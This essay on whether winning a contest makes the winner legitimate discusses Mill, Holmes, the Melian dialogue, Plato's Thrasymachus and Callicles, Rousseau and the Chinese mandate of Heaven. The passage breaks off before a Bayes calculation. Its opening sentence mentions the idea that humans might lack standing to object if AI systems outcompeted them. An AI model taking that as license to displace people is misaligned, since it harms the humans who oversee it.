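# Does winning a competition make the winner legitimate? The "who am I to judge" argument and its limits

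## What the argument says and what winning is supposed to establish

Some people hold that when one side wins a war, a revolution or some other contest, those who live with the result should accept the winner, whatever they thought of it beforehand, because nobody is in a position to judge it by other values. This argument appears in politics, law, biology and economics. It has recently entered the debate about artificial intelligence, where some people ask what standing humans would have to object if AI systems outcompeted them. Its everyday form is the question "who am I to judge?", and it can be called the argument from humility. It differs from the right of the stronger, the claim that superior power by itself gives a right to rule. Because the argument from humility starts from self-doubt, it can appeal even to someone who finds that claim repellent.

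In steps, it runs:

1. My values are products of my time and upbringing.
2. I have no neutral standpoint from which to rank them above a rival's.
3. A contest between us settles the matter without my bias.
4. So I should accept the winner.

John Stuart Mill made the point about upbringing in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing, and that it never troubles him that he trusts the opinions of one "world" rather than another by accident. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a justice of the US Supreme Court, applied the thought to himself in *Natural Law* (1918), an essay against the idea that some laws bind everyone everywhere. Holmes traced his love of granite rocks and barberry bushes to his earliest joys among them. He thought early associations generally determine what people most love and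 revere.

The argument then claims that there is no neutral standpoint for ranking two sets of values, because any measure used to rank them is likely to be one of the values in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) reports that the philosopher David Wong contrasts moralities that put family and community first with moralities that put individual rights first. A rights-centred society ranks higher if the measure is freedom to choose one's own life, but a family-centred society does if the measure is how well people look after their parents. Holmes compared such deep preferences to a taste for beer, which no argument can produce, and accepted that an opponent's "grounds are just as good as ours" so far as anyone can see. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association took the same position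 about whole cultures, saying that no one can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

The result of a battle does not depend on what either side thinks of its own values, so it seems free of the bias in each side's own judgment. When Holmes was young, he used to say that truth was the majority vote of the nation that could lick all the others. In 1918 he still thought this was partly right, because people test truth by whether a majority, present or imagined, favours their view.

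A year later he gave the idea a gentler form. The Supreme Court had upheld twenty-year sentences on a group of Russian immigrants for leaflets attacking the dispatch of American troops after the Russian Revolution. Holmes dissented, writing that the best test of truth is an idea's power to get itself accepted "in the competition of the market" (reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)*). Ideas win that competition by persuasion rather than force. Holmes (1925), in *Dissenting Opinion in Gitlow v. New York*, came closer to the argument's conclusion. He wrote that if the dominant forces of the community will in the long run accept the belief in a dictatorship of the working class, free speech can only mean that such beliefs should get their chance and "have their way".

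Even so, none of these texts tells the losing side to change its mind. In his Abrams dissent, Holmes called the defendants' creed one of "ignorance and immaturity". In his 1918 essay, he expected people to keep fighting for the kind of world they want, while admitting that their enemies do so just as sincerely.

### Why decent people find it attractive

The plainest reason to defer to the outcome of a contest is modesty. Mill remarked that everyone admits to being fallible, yet few people take any precaution against it. Deferring to the outcome looks like such a precaution, though Mill, who was arguing against censorship, recommended leaving every opinion open to challenge instead. People also have some cause to distrust their own certainty in the middle of a fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism describes a psychological study which found that people in a competitive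 exchange were more inclined than cooperating people to think moral questions have a single right answer. Another study in the entry suggests that wanting to punish someone has the same effect.

The reluctance to impose one's views has a history. For much of the modern era, most Europeans thought their moral values were superior to those of other cultures. Franz Boas and his students Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead were among the anthropologists who attacked this assumption in the twentieth century, and their discipline had studied other ways of life in detail. People who remember what colonial governments did in the name of civilisation also have reason to hesitate before calling a rival's values inferior. Psychologists have found some correlation between accepting moral relativism and being tolerant, but this does not show that relativism commits a person to tolerance, and most philosophers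 think it does not.

The argument also draws on past convictions that later generations rejected. In 1958, 4 per cent of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021, 94 per cent did, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. Mill's example was the Athenian court that put Socrates to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. He thought there was every reason to believe that the judges honestly found Socrates guilty. He added that every age has held many opinions that later ages found absurd, and that future ages will reject many opinions that are now common. A person who takes that seriously has to wonder which of their own convictions will be among them.

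### Five things a victory might give

The word "accept" in the conclusion is loose. A person who accepts a winner might be conceding any or all of the following.

- *Power* is the ability to get one's way even when others resist. This is roughly the definition of the sociologist Max Weber, which Schütt (2005), in *Contractarian approaches to legitimacy in normative international relations theory*, quotes.
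- *A claim to be obeyed* exists when people have good reason to do as the winner orders. At its weakest the reason is prudence. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), imagined a brigand with a pistol at the edge of a wood: the traveller hands over the purse, but would have no duty to do so if there were a way to keep it. The reason can also be concern for others, when defiance would restart the killing.
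- *A right to rule* is an entitlement to give orders. Most people think that it brings with it a duty to obey, even for someone who could safely disobey. Some contests, elections above all, seem to give the winner such a right because of the rules under which they take place.
- *Evidence of merit* means that the victory is a sign of something good in the winner, such as a juster cause, truer ideas or a more capable government. Like any evidence, it can mislead.
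- *The authority to set the standard of value* means that, after the victory, good is whatever the winner calls good. Here there is no room for error. A thermometer can be wrong about the temperature, but the metal bar that once defined the metre could not be wrong about the length of a metre.

An invented civil war shows how a side can win without being legitimate. After four years of fighting, an army from the highlands takes a country's capital and drives out the elected government. It shoots three hundred prisoners, closes the schools that teach in the language of the coastal minority, and announces that loyalty to the nation is the highest virtue. A pharmacist in the capital, who supported the losing side, has to decide what to think of her new rulers.

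She grants that the new government has power, since its soldiers hold the roads and its officials collect the taxes. She also grants it a claim to be obeyed. She keeps the curfew and registers her stock of morphine, partly from fear and partly because the government runs the only hospitals and more fighting would kill some of her customers.

She does not think the highlanders have a right to rule. Nobody in the capital chose them, and she would see no duty to hand over a deserter if she could shelter him without endangering the neighbours. She also does not take their victory as evidence of merit. She thinks they won because a neighbouring state sold them artillery and the coastal harvest failed twice, and neither fact bears on whose cause was better. They may have had the better generals, but that is merit in the conduct of war. Finally, she denies that they can set the standard of value.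 Shooting prisoners was wrong before the capital fell, and she thinks it is still wrong, whatever it is called in the new schoolbooks.

What she denies is consistent with everything she has granted. Other people in the city could accept and reject different claims. Her brother might think that a peace treaty gave the highlanders a right to rule because both sides signed it, but still attribute their victory to luck. A historian might take the mass desertions from the old army as evidence that the old government was corrupt, but deny that its corruption entitles anyone else to govern.

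Not every philosopher would accept the pharmacist's distinction between a claim to be obeyed and a right to rule. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people who promise to obey a threatening power create a sovereign as legitimate as one they set up by agreement among themselves, and that it stays legitimate as long as it protects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) concludes that Hobbes does not distinguish effective authority from legitimate authority. If he is right, and if keeping the curfew in return for protection amounts to a promise, the pharmacist has conceded the right to rule along with the claim to be obeyed. That would not settle whether the highlanders deserved to win.

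### Legitimacy and acceptance

People often confuse having subjects who obey with having a right to rule, partly because the word "legitimacy" often covers both. In Weber's sense, a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in it, because it has been there for a long time, because they trust the ruler personally, or because they trust the legality of its rules. He used the concept to explain behaviour, because he thought faith in an order produces more stable conduct than self-interest or habit does. Philosophers more often use the word for the right itself. Many of them hold that a *de facto* authority claims a right to rule and enough people acquiesce for it to be effective, while a legitimate authority actually has the right. It helps to use "legitimacy" for having a right to rule or to be accepted, and "acceptance" for the fact that people obey or approve of a winner, whatever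 their reasons.

Suppose that ten years after the war, approval of the highland government has risen from 20 to 80 per cent. A social scientist in Weber's tradition might report that its legitimacy has grown. Whether the highlanders now have a right to rule depends on what gives a government that right, and theories differ. John Locke based it on consent, express or tacit, so a rise in approval could matter a good deal. But he held that even consent does not make a government legitimate if it suspends natural law, the moral rules that he thought bind people before any state exists. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that does not depend on approval. It asks whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following the government's orders than by relying on their own judgement. David Beetham, a critic of Weber, argued that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs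 justify it, which requires more than their believing it legitimate. If the people of the capital believe that only an election can give a right to rule, the highlanders fail Beetham's test however high their approval.

A right to rule also requires less than justice. The political philosopher John Rawls held that institutions may be legitimate and still unjust. So someone who came to accept the highlanders' right to govern could keep calling the school closures unjust.

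### Realism, relativism and scepticism

The premise that nobody has a neutral standpoint is also ambiguous, because people disagree about what a value judgement is. The pharmacist's view that it was wrong to shoot the prisoners is one such judgement.

Moral realists think that this judgement is meant to state a fact, much as "there were three hundred prisoners" is, and that at least some judgements of this kind are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats these two claims as common ground among realists. Some add that the facts do not depend on human opinion, and this fuller view is the one that matters for winners. On that view, if it was wrong to shoot the prisoners, it stays wrong even after the highlanders have persuaded everyone alive that it was right. Realism does not imply that any particular person is right about the facts.

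For moral relativists, a judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some society or person. The pharmacist's judgement of the shootings may be true by the code of the coast and false by a highland code that prescribes death for captured rebels, even if circumstances in the two places are the same, and there is no further fact about which code is right. Relativists disagree about whose standards to apply. Most apply those of the person judging, so the pharmacist can still condemn the shootings by her own code. Others apply those of the people being judged, so they would judge the highlanders by the highland code.

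Moral scepticism is the view that no value judgement is true, or that none can be known. A sceptic about moral truth might say that "it was wrong" is neither true nor false, like a boo at a sports match, or that it is false because the world contains no moral facts. A sceptic about moral knowledge accepts that the pharmacist's judgement could be true but denies that she or anyone else can know it. Neither kind of sceptic has to be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) points out that people who doubt that any moral belief is justified can hold such beliefs as strongly as anyone and act on them just as well. A sceptical pharmacist might still risk her life to hide the next prisoner.

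Realists, relativists and sceptics can all say "I have no neutral standpoint", but they mean different things by it. A realist means that upbringing may stop people from seeing which values are right. A relativist means that no standpoint exists outside every moral code, and a sceptic doubts that any standpoint would yield moral truth or knowledge. Each claim has to be tested separately before anyone uses it as a reason to accept the winner.

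## Athens and Melos: the right of the stronger

In 416 BC, sixteen years into its war with Sparta, Athens sent thirty-eight ships and more than three thousand soldiers to Melos, a small island in the Aegean. Melos was a Spartan colony that had refused to join the Athenian empire and stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys, who asked the island's leaders to give way to a stronger power and made no appeal to humility. In *The Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian historian Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue, much of which he probably composed himself.

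The Melian leaders heard the envoys away from the people and objected at once that the Athenians had come as "judges in your own cause". They said they would get war if they had the better case and held to it, and slavery if they gave in. The envoys replied that they would discuss only how Melos could survive. They offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute.

Since the envoys would not talk about justice, the Melians argued from Athenian interests. They said that everyone gains from a custom that lets people in danger appeal to what is fair, and that Athens might need it most, because its fall would bring the heaviest vengeance. The envoys were content to take that risk. They said that a rival power like Sparta was less terrible to the people it defeated than subjects who overthrow their own rulers. The Melians offered to be friendly and neutral, but the envoys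 refused because their subjects would take Melian friendship as a sign of Athenian weakness. The Melians warned that an attack on them would make every other neutral state expect to be next. The envoys replied that they worried less about the mainland states than about independent islanders and resentful subjects.

That left the Melians with hope, the gods and Sparta. The Athenian envoys called hope a comfort for people with resources to spare. They said they knew no people more ready than the Spartans to treat whatever suited them as just, and that the Spartans were unlikely to cross a sea that Athens controlled.

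The Melians refused to give up the freedom of their seven-hundred-year-old city. The Athenians built a wall around it and left a force to starve it out. The Melians twice captured part of the Athenian lines, but no Spartan help came. In the winter Athens sent reinforcements, someone inside betrayed the city, and the Melians surrendered without conditions. The Athenians killed all the grown men they had taken, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent five hundred settlers of their own.

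The Athenian envoys predicted the course of the war better than the Melians did, especially what Sparta would do. Their success is some evidence that they judged military odds well, but it has no bearing on whether Athens had any right to be on the island.

### What the envoys claimed

The Athenian envoys say very little about right, despite their reputation for saying that might makes right. They begin by declining to argue that Athens earned its empire by defeating the Persians or that Melos had wronged Athens, though either argument would have given them a claim of justice. They call such arguments "specious pretences" that nobody would believe. They say that questions of right arise only when the two sides are equally strong, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Someone who thought that power made him just would have no reason to avoid the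 subject, since his greater power would prove he was in the right.

Later the envoys report that their subjects think one side has as much right as the other, and that states stay independent only if they are strong. Without disputing this view, the envoys use it as a reason to conquer Melos, because sparing the island would look like fear.

The Athenian envoys come closest to defending themselves when the Melians say that the gods will help "just men fighting against unjust". They reply that Athens is acting as people believe the gods act and as people treat one another, since gods and men alike "by a necessary law of their nature" rule wherever they can. They do not claim that the Melians are the unjust ones. They say that Athens did not make this law, and that the Melians would act on it too if they had the same power.

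"You would have done the same" may be true, and may even work as an excuse, but it does not give anyone a right. Two burglars could truthfully say it to each other. Athenian speakers sometimes went further, though. *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, a scholarly article, points out that what the envoys say recurs in other speeches openly meant to justify the empire. At Melos, the envoys claimed power and offered a prudent reason to obey, the same kind of reason as the brigand's pistol. They did not ask the Melians to recognise a right to rule, see merit in an Athenian victory or revise their idea of justice.

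### Thrasymachus: justice as the advantage of the stronger

Two characters in the dialogues of the Athenian philosopher Plato do make claims about justice. One is Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, who bursts into a conversation in *Republic* and announces that justice is nothing else than "the advantage of the stronger". By the stronger he means whoever governs. He argues that every government, whether a democracy or a tyranny, makes laws that suit itself, tells its subjects that it is just to obey them, and punishes anyone who does not.

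Socrates gets Thrasymachus to agree that it is just to obey rulers and that rulers sometimes mistake their own advantage. Suppose a tyrant orders a tax that will ruin his own treasury. On Thrasymachus's account, paying it is just because the tyrant commands it, but also unjust because it harms the stronger, so he has to give up one of his claims. Cleitophon, a bystander, suggests an easy repair, that justice is whatever the rulers *believe* to be to their advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this. He says that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, at that moment, a ruler in the precise sense, just as a doctor who misjudges a case is not then acting as a doctor.

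This reply weakens the case for deferring to winners. Thrasymachus's ruler in the precise sense is an expert who never errs, but an army that takes a capital puts a fallible person in charge. Socrates then argues that an expert ruler would serve the people he rules, as a doctor serves the patient and a ship's pilot looks after the crew. Thrasymachus answers that a shepherd does not fatten sheep for the good of the sheep. This is hard to dismiss as a remark about actual governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* observes that Socrates nowhere refutes the charge that rulers in existing societies abuse the language of justice for their own benefit.

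Thrasymachus goes on to praise tyranny. He says that cities punish and despise temple robbers, burglars and swindlers, but that when a man seizes everyone's property and enslaves the citizens as well, people call him happy and blessed. Thrasymachus still calls this injustice, in its most complete form. On his account, the tyrant's success changes what other people are willing to call him but does not make him just.

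This is hard to reconcile with his definition, and scholars have never agreed on how to do it. The Stanford entry reads his slogans as an attempt to debunk justice while still using the word in its ordinary sense. Others think he advocates natural right and believes it is just for the strong to rule the weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)* lists Eduard Zeller and Leo Strauss among them. If they are right, he belongs with the second of Plato's characters, Callicles.

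### Callicles: what nature is supposed to show

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions, openly defends the right of the stronger. He argues that the weak make the laws because they are the majority, and that they call it unjust to want more than one's neighbours because equality suits them. They take the strongest children and tame them like young lions. But Callicles thinks nature shows that it is right for the better to have more than the worse, so if one of these lions breaks loose and makes himself master, that is natural justice. As evidence he cites the behaviour of animals, Darius's invasion of Scythia and Xerxes' invasion of Greece.

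The envoys at Melos called the domination of the weak by the strong a law of nature. Callicles adds that it is just. According to the Stanford entry, he reasons that nature can show what natural justice is, that nature is visible where moral conventions have no hold, among animals and between states, and that the strong there dominate and exploit the weak. He concludes that it is just for them to do so. Readers since David Hume have tended to attack the first step, arguing that how things are does not settle how they ought to be. Appeals to nature after Darwin face the same difficulty. Plato could not consistently make that objection, because he also drew ethical conclusions from nature. His Socrates instead says that Callicles has misread nature, since friendship and order hold the universe together.

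Socrates also has a shorter argument, which relies only on Callicles's own claims. He asks whether "better" and "stronger" mean the same, and Callicles says plainly that they do. Socrates then points out that the many are stronger than the one, since by Callicles's own account they impose their laws on him. Their laws are therefore the laws of the stronger, and so of the better, which makes them right by nature. The many believe that justice means equal shares and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, so by Callicles's rule equality is right by nature.

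If Callicles had answered that he was comparing people one at a time, he would have lost his best examples, because Xerxes, like the Athenian majority, was strong only by having many people on his side. Another problem with the examples, which the Stanford entry also mentions, is that both invasions were notorious failures. If the stronger side is the one that wins, Xerxes was on the weaker side and had no natural right to Greece.

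Callicles says he never meant that a pack of slaves with nothing to offer but physical strength could make the law. By "better" he means wiser, and he thinks one wise man ought to rule ten thousand fools and have more than they do. Socrates asks whether a doctor, who knows most about food, should therefore eat the most, and whether the best weaver should own the biggest coat. Callicles, by now irritated, says he means people who are wise about running a state and brave enough to carry out their plans. Plato then has Socrates complain that Callicles never says the same thing about the same subject, since he first defined the better as the stronger, then as the wiser, and now as the more courageous.

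When Callicles replaces "stronger" with "wiser", he gives up the right of the stronger. If wisdom entitles a person to rule, a wise man is still entitled after a crowd overpowers him, and the crowd gains no right to rule by winning. Callicles is judging that the wrong side won when the many prevailed, which nobody is in a position to do according to the argument from humility. A victory might still be *evidence* of wisdom or courage, but then somebody has to check whether the winner is wise, and a list of battles will not be enough. Even a doctor's real knowledge of food, which is a good reason to let him distribute it, does little to justify his eating it himself.

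Knoll (2021), in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law*, takes Callicles to be defending a natural right of the best citizens to rule over the crowd for their own advantage. On that reading, he was always an aristocrat, and "strength" was a poor word for what he admired. Many readers have felt that Socrates never refutes Callicles' central position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that Socrates mostly attacks his ideas about virtue and pleasure, and leaves open whether someone could rebuild natural justice on a different basis. Anyone who tries will have to explain what makes a person superior, and Callicles himself gave up the view that winning does.

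### Rousseau: why force adds no right

Socrates beat Callicles by asking who the stronger really are. Rousseau did not need to settle that question, because he supposed for the sake of argument that force does create right and worked out what would follow.

He begins by saying that force is a physical power, and that people yield to it because they must or because it is wise, not because they have a duty to. If force did produce a right, that right would depend on the force behind it and would pass to any greater force that came along. Anyone who could disobey and get away with it would then be entitled to disobey, and all that would matter is becoming the strongest.

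Rights are useful mainly when force is absent. A landlord's right to the rent matters in the months when nobody is forcing the tenant to pay. The right of the stronger, which Rousseau is examining, disappears in exactly those months. People need no duty to make them obey while they are being forced to, and the theory says their duty ends when the force does. So the word "right" adds nothing to the word "force". Rousseau treats the old precept to obey the powers that be in the same way. If it means that people should yield to force, he says, it is good advice, but nobody has ever broken it.

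A defender could reply that victory gives a lasting title. A person who buys a field still owns it after the seller has spent the money, and perhaps a conqueror keeps his right after his army goes home. Rousseau's argument does not rule this out. But the defender must then explain why the title lasts, by citing something like a promise, a long period of peaceful possession, or rules that both sides had accepted beforehand. These are all different from superior force, and a conqueror may or may not have them.

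Rousseau deals with the promise in his next chapter. Earlier writers, Hugo Grotius among them, had said that a victor may kill the defeated, who can therefore buy their lives with their liberty, to everyone's benefit. Rousseau answers that soldiers who lay down their arms stop being enemies and become merely men again, and nobody has a right to take their lives. The victor is charging for something that was never his. The envoys had proposed much the same bargain at Melos when they said that the Melians would gain by submitting before they suffered the worst, and that Athens would gain by not destroying them. (Hobbes, who thought that promises made out of fear are binding, would have held the Melians to it if they had accepted.)

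### The defeat of Athens

Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC, and any right of the stronger passed to its enemies. Xenophon's *Hellenica* describes how the news arrived at night and wailing spread from the harbour up to the city. Nobody slept, and the Athenians mourned for the dead, but far more for themselves, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and to many other Greek peoples.

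On his way to blockade Athens, the Spartan commander Lysander gathered as many of the surviving Melians as he could and gave them back their state. It seems more natural to say that the Melians got back what was already theirs than that they gained a new right to it, and this makes sense only if they had kept some claim to the island while they had no power. If power makes right, the five hundred Athenian settlers had a right to Melos until Lysander's ships came into view, and the Melians then had one for as long as the ships stayed strong enough, but hardly anyone would describe the event that way. Rousseau adds that a people that throws off its master is at worst regaining its liberty by "the same right as took it away".

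Xenophon writes that the besieged Athenians saw no escape from suffering what they had inflicted on small states "not in retaliation, but in wantonness and unjustly". The word "unjustly" may be Xenophon's and not theirs, and people can dread revenge without thinking they deserve it. Still, an Athenian who believed in the right of the stronger could have argued only that killing him and selling his children was not in Sparta's interest, not that it was unjust.

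In the spring of 404 BC, the Spartans had to decide what to do with defeated Athens. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy it. The Spartans said they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service in the worst dangers Greece had faced, meaning the Persian Wars. Twelve years earlier, the Athenian envoys at Melos had dismissed their city's part in defeating Persia as an argument nobody would believe. Sparta let the Athenians remain free, but Athens had to pull down its long walls and the walls of its port, surrender all but twelve of its ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta in war.

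Sparta also gained a disarmed ally, so it may have acted as much from self-interest as from gratitude. The Athenian envoys had been right that Sparta would be a milder conqueror than a rebellious subject would be, but the Melians had also been right to warn them that Athens might one day need the custom of listening to appeals to fairness.

### The realist's answer

Modern political realists, who explain relations between states by power and self-interest, can fairly reply that they never claimed any right for the strong. The envoys told the Melians how powerful states behave, and describing that behavior does not endorse it. Some scholars read Thrasymachus the same way; Knoll discusses the view that he is simply a sociologist of power. Rousseau's argument does not refute this position, because it shows only that force is useless as a source of right. Realist advice can also be sound. More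 Melians might have survived if they had thought harder about whether Sparta would come to help them.

The envoys' claim that men rule wherever they can is a description, so it has to fit the facts. In 404 the Spartans could have enslaved Athens but settled for less. A realist may answer that moderation served Sparta's long-term interests, and perhaps it did, but a realist who finds a hidden interest behind every decision after the event isn't predicting anything. No law of nature compelled the Athenians to kill the men of Melos, either. They chose to do it after the Melians had surrendered, though only months before they had been willing to leave the Melians on their land in return for tribute.

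More seriously, the realist's answer gives no one a reason to accept the winner except fear of what the winner will do. Realists can say that the Melians were unwise to resist, but realism gives them no grounds to say that Athens had a right to the island, that the Melians did wrong by fighting for it, or that a historian who calls the killings a crime is mistaken. Realists may call the killings a crime themselves. Anyone who starts from "the strong do what they can" and concludes that people *ought* to accept the strong has added a premise about what ought to happen, as Callicles did openly.

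## Chinese dynasties: victory as a sign of Heaven's approval

Around 1046 BC the Zhou, a people from the western edge of the Chinese world, overthrew the Shang kings they had served. Unlike the Athenian envoys at Melos more than six hundred years later, they offered their victory as evidence that they deserved to rule. They said that Heaven, the highest power in their religion, had given them the victory. On their account, a king rules by Heaven's mandate. Heaven withdraws the mandate from a king who governs badly and gives it to someone better, and a successful rebellion shows that Heaven has done this.

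The *Book of Documents*, a collection of early royal addresses, contains a speech in which the Duke of Zhou, the conqueror's brother, made this case to officials of the fallen Shang dynasty. He told them that his small state would never have dared to seek the throne on its own account. He reminded them that their own archives described how the Shang had taken the mandate from an earlier dynasty, the Xia. Shang loyalists could hardly reply that rebellion is always wrong, since that would have condemned their own dynasty's founder.

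Under the mandate, unlike under the right of the stronger, a king who rules badly can lose his right to rule even while he has the larger army. The Zhou accepted that this could happen to them. In another speech in the collection, a minister warns the young Zhou king that the Xia and the Shang both lost the mandate early because they neglected their virtue.

### Mencius and the people of Yan

The king of Qi once argued to Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, that his victory over the state of Yan justified annexing it. He had conquered Yan, which was as strong as his own state, in fifty days. In passage 1B10 of the *Mencius*, the book of the philosopher's conversations, the king says that human strength alone could not have done this, and that Heaven may punish him if he does not annex Yan. Mencius does not respond to the point about speed. He tells the king to annex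 Yan if its people would be pleased, and otherwise not to.

The people of Yan had welcomed the invaders with food and drink, hoping for relief from bad government. The army then killed some of them, put others in chains and pulled down the ancestral temple. Mencius advised the king to release the prisoners, consult the people about a new ruler and go home. The king stayed. When Yan rebelled, he admitted he was ashamed to face Mencius.

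The same king asked, in passage 1B8, whether a subject may kill his ruler, as the founder of the Zhou had killed the last Shang king. Mencius answered that a man who violates benevolence and righteousness is a mere fellow. He said he had heard that one such fellow, the Shang king, was punished, but not that a ruler was murdered. On this view, the Shang king forfeited his standing as ruler by what he did, and would have forfeited it even if the rebels had lost. Their victory allowed them to carry out the punishment.

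In passage 5A5, Mencius uses the story of the legendary emperors Yao and Shun to explain how Heaven makes its choice known. He says that only Heaven can give someone the realm, so Yao could only put Shun forward. Heaven does not speak, but when Yao had Shun preside over the sacrifices, the spirits accepted them, and when he put Shun in charge of affairs, the people were content. Shun served for twenty-eight years, and after Yao died he withdrew in favor of Yao's son. But the lords who came to pay homage went to Shun instead, as did people with lawsuits, and he took the throne only after that. Mencius adds that if Shun had moved into the palace and put pressure on the son, it would have been usurpation.

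Mencius has two standards besides victory, the ruler's conduct and the people's willingness. The people's willingness is a kind of acceptance, which a conqueror can get by frightening everyone. Mencius partly guards against this, because Shun had worked for decades before anyone chose him and had withdrawn by the time they did.

### Which emperor was the real one?

Later historians had to settle questions of legitimacy because they dated events by emperors' reign titles. When several men claimed to be emperor at once, writing a date seemed to mean taking a side. Historians argued about *zhengtong*, or legitimate succession, a term that combines the words for "proper" and "unity".

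The Three Kingdoms were a notoriously hard case. In 220 the last Han emperor gave up his throne under pressure to the founder of Wei, a state in the north. A year later Liu Bei, who claimed descent from the Han imperial family, declared himself emperor of a south-western state that historians call Shu-Han. A third kingdom, Wu, held the south-east. Wei conquered Shu-Han in 263, but the Jin dynasty replaced Wei two years later. Jin reunited the country in 280.

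Sima Guang, an eleventh-century Song dynasty statesman, covered these events in the *Zizhi Tongjian*, or *Comprehensive Mirror for Aid in Government*, a chronicle of more than 1,300 years that he wrote to guide the emperor. In a comment under the year 221, as translated in Taiwan Review's *Historians of Sung* (1969), he writes that he, "being stupid, is surely not qualified" to know which earlier dynasties were legitimate. Ng and Wang (2005), in *Mirroring the Past*, translate a later sentence in which he says he does "not presume to understand the transitions of political legitimacy" and speaks of regimes only in terms of their actual efforts and accomplishments.

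Officials routinely called themselves stupid when they addressed the throne, but Sima Guang also had arguments. He went through the usual tests of legitimacy and found that none of them worked. Some dynasties that people considered legitimate had not received the throne from a predecessor. If holding part of the Chinese heartland were enough, a string of short-lived warlord states would also qualify. Virtue was no better a test, because tiny states had had good rulers and great dynasties had had bad ones. He also had reason to distrust the people who used these tests. When China split into north and south, southern historians called the northerners "slaves with bound hair", and the northerners called them "island barbarians".

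Sima Guang then adopted a test of his own. He wrote that a ruler who fails to unite the realm "only has the name of Son of Heaven without actually being one" (translated in Liu, 2018, *Political legitimacy in Chinese history*). He said he was unfit to judge and accepted whoever won everything, as in the argument from humility, but he was still making a judgment when he chose unification over other tests. He also began his comment by explaining what rulers are for. People cannot govern themselves, he wrote, so they need someone to prevent violence, protect their lives, reward good and punish evil. If unification matters because it stops the fighting, then the standard is the people's safety, which a conqueror could fail to provide even after uniting the country.

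Sima Guang may also be making a point about the title "Son of Heaven". The Son of Heaven rules everything under Heaven, so a man who rules a third of it is not one, however good he is. On that reading, unification establishes what a ruler has, but not whether he deserves it. This fits the rest of the comment, in which Sima Guang says that readers should decide for themselves what was good and bad. But he freely gave his own opinions about rulers' conduct. According to Ng and Wang, he held that a ruler needs benevolence, sagacity and strength, and that a state perishes when its ruler has none of them.

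He still had to date the years after 220, and used the reign titles of Wei. He explained that he needed a single chronology and did not mean to honour one state over another. Ng and Wang nevertheless write that he treated Wei as legitimate, which contradicts his own explanation.

Ouyang Xiu, an older historian at the same court, set a harder test. As Liu translates him, *zheng* is the means of putting in order what is not yet in order, and *tong* is the means of uniting what is not yet united. By this test, a legitimate dynasty had to govern rightly as well as hold the whole country. Ouyang Xiu found that no dynasty was legitimate from 220 to 265, from 316 to 581 or from 907 to 960, a total of 363 years. He accused earlier scholars of counting unqualified dynasties as legitimate to make the line look unbroken.

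His moral test was flexible, however. He accepted the Qin and the Sui, two dynasties with a reputation for cruelty, because they had gained control of the whole country. According to Ng and Wang, he thought that a regime that began without virtue could become legitimate by holding on to power and bringing peace.

### Zhu Xi and the losing side

The philosopher Zhu Xi, writing a century after Sima Guang, thought that a person living in the Three Kingdoms would have needed better guidance than Sima Guang gave. Lee (2009), in *Making Moral Decisions*, quotes his complaint that Sima Guang regarded Wei as legitimate and, in those days, "would have served the Wei". As Lee says, this misses the point of Sima Guang's comment. But Zhu Xi was asking which of the three courts a decent official should have worked for, a question that a neutral chronology cannot answer.

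He and his students reworked the chronicle as the *Outline and Details*, which treats Shu-Han, the first of the three to fall, as the legitimate dynasty. The reason was descent, since Liu Bei's state continued the house of Han. A set of rules for the work even regulates the verbs. In the Taiwan Review translation, a legitimate emperor is "deceased", while a usurper who took the title merely "died". (Scholars disagree about whether Zhu Xi wrote these rules himself.)

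In his sixties Zhu Xi changed his mind and said that none of the three kingdoms had been legitimate, because none had united China. Ng and Wang take this as a move towards judging legitimacy by political success. Lee disagrees, pointing out that the *Outline and Details* already counted the Qin as legitimate once it had unified the country, despite its extreme cruelty. Zhu Xi distinguished legitimacy from uprightness. He said that a power that unites the world has legitimacy, and "Whether it is upright or not depends on what it does." This supports Lee's reading, though it does not explain why he had earlier treated descent as enough to make Shu-Han legitimate. Even after he changed his mind, Zhu Xi thought that people should have supported Shu-Han.

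His own position may have influenced him. The Song had lost northern China to the Jurchen in 1127, so his dynasty, like Shu-Han, had a good pedigree but controlled only part of the country. A later loyalist, Zheng Sixiao, went further. In about 1278, as the Mongols were completing their conquest, he wrote that ruling all under Heaven does not by itself make anyone legitimate, and that only a sage ruler can be legitimate. He put his essays in an iron casket and dropped it down a well, where it lay until about 1638. Liu shows that Zheng also thought no non-Chinese dynasty could be legitimate, whatever it did. His standard did not depend on who won, but it was partly prejudice, which makes Sima Guang's reluctance to rank dynasties easier to sympathise with.

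### What a victory is evidence of

None of these writers worked out how strong a sign of merit a victory would be. They would have needed to know what share of rebels deserved to rule, and how often deserving and undeserving rebels won. Suppose there are 200 rebellions, and the rebels deserve to rule in half of them. An observer judges this by something other than the fighting, such as how the rebels treat prisoners and whether they let farmers keep enough to eat. If deserving rebels win 60 per cent of the time and undeserving rebels win 50 per cent, there will be 60 deserving winners and 50 undeserving ones, so about 55 per cent of the winners (60 out of 110) deserved to rule.

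Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one line:

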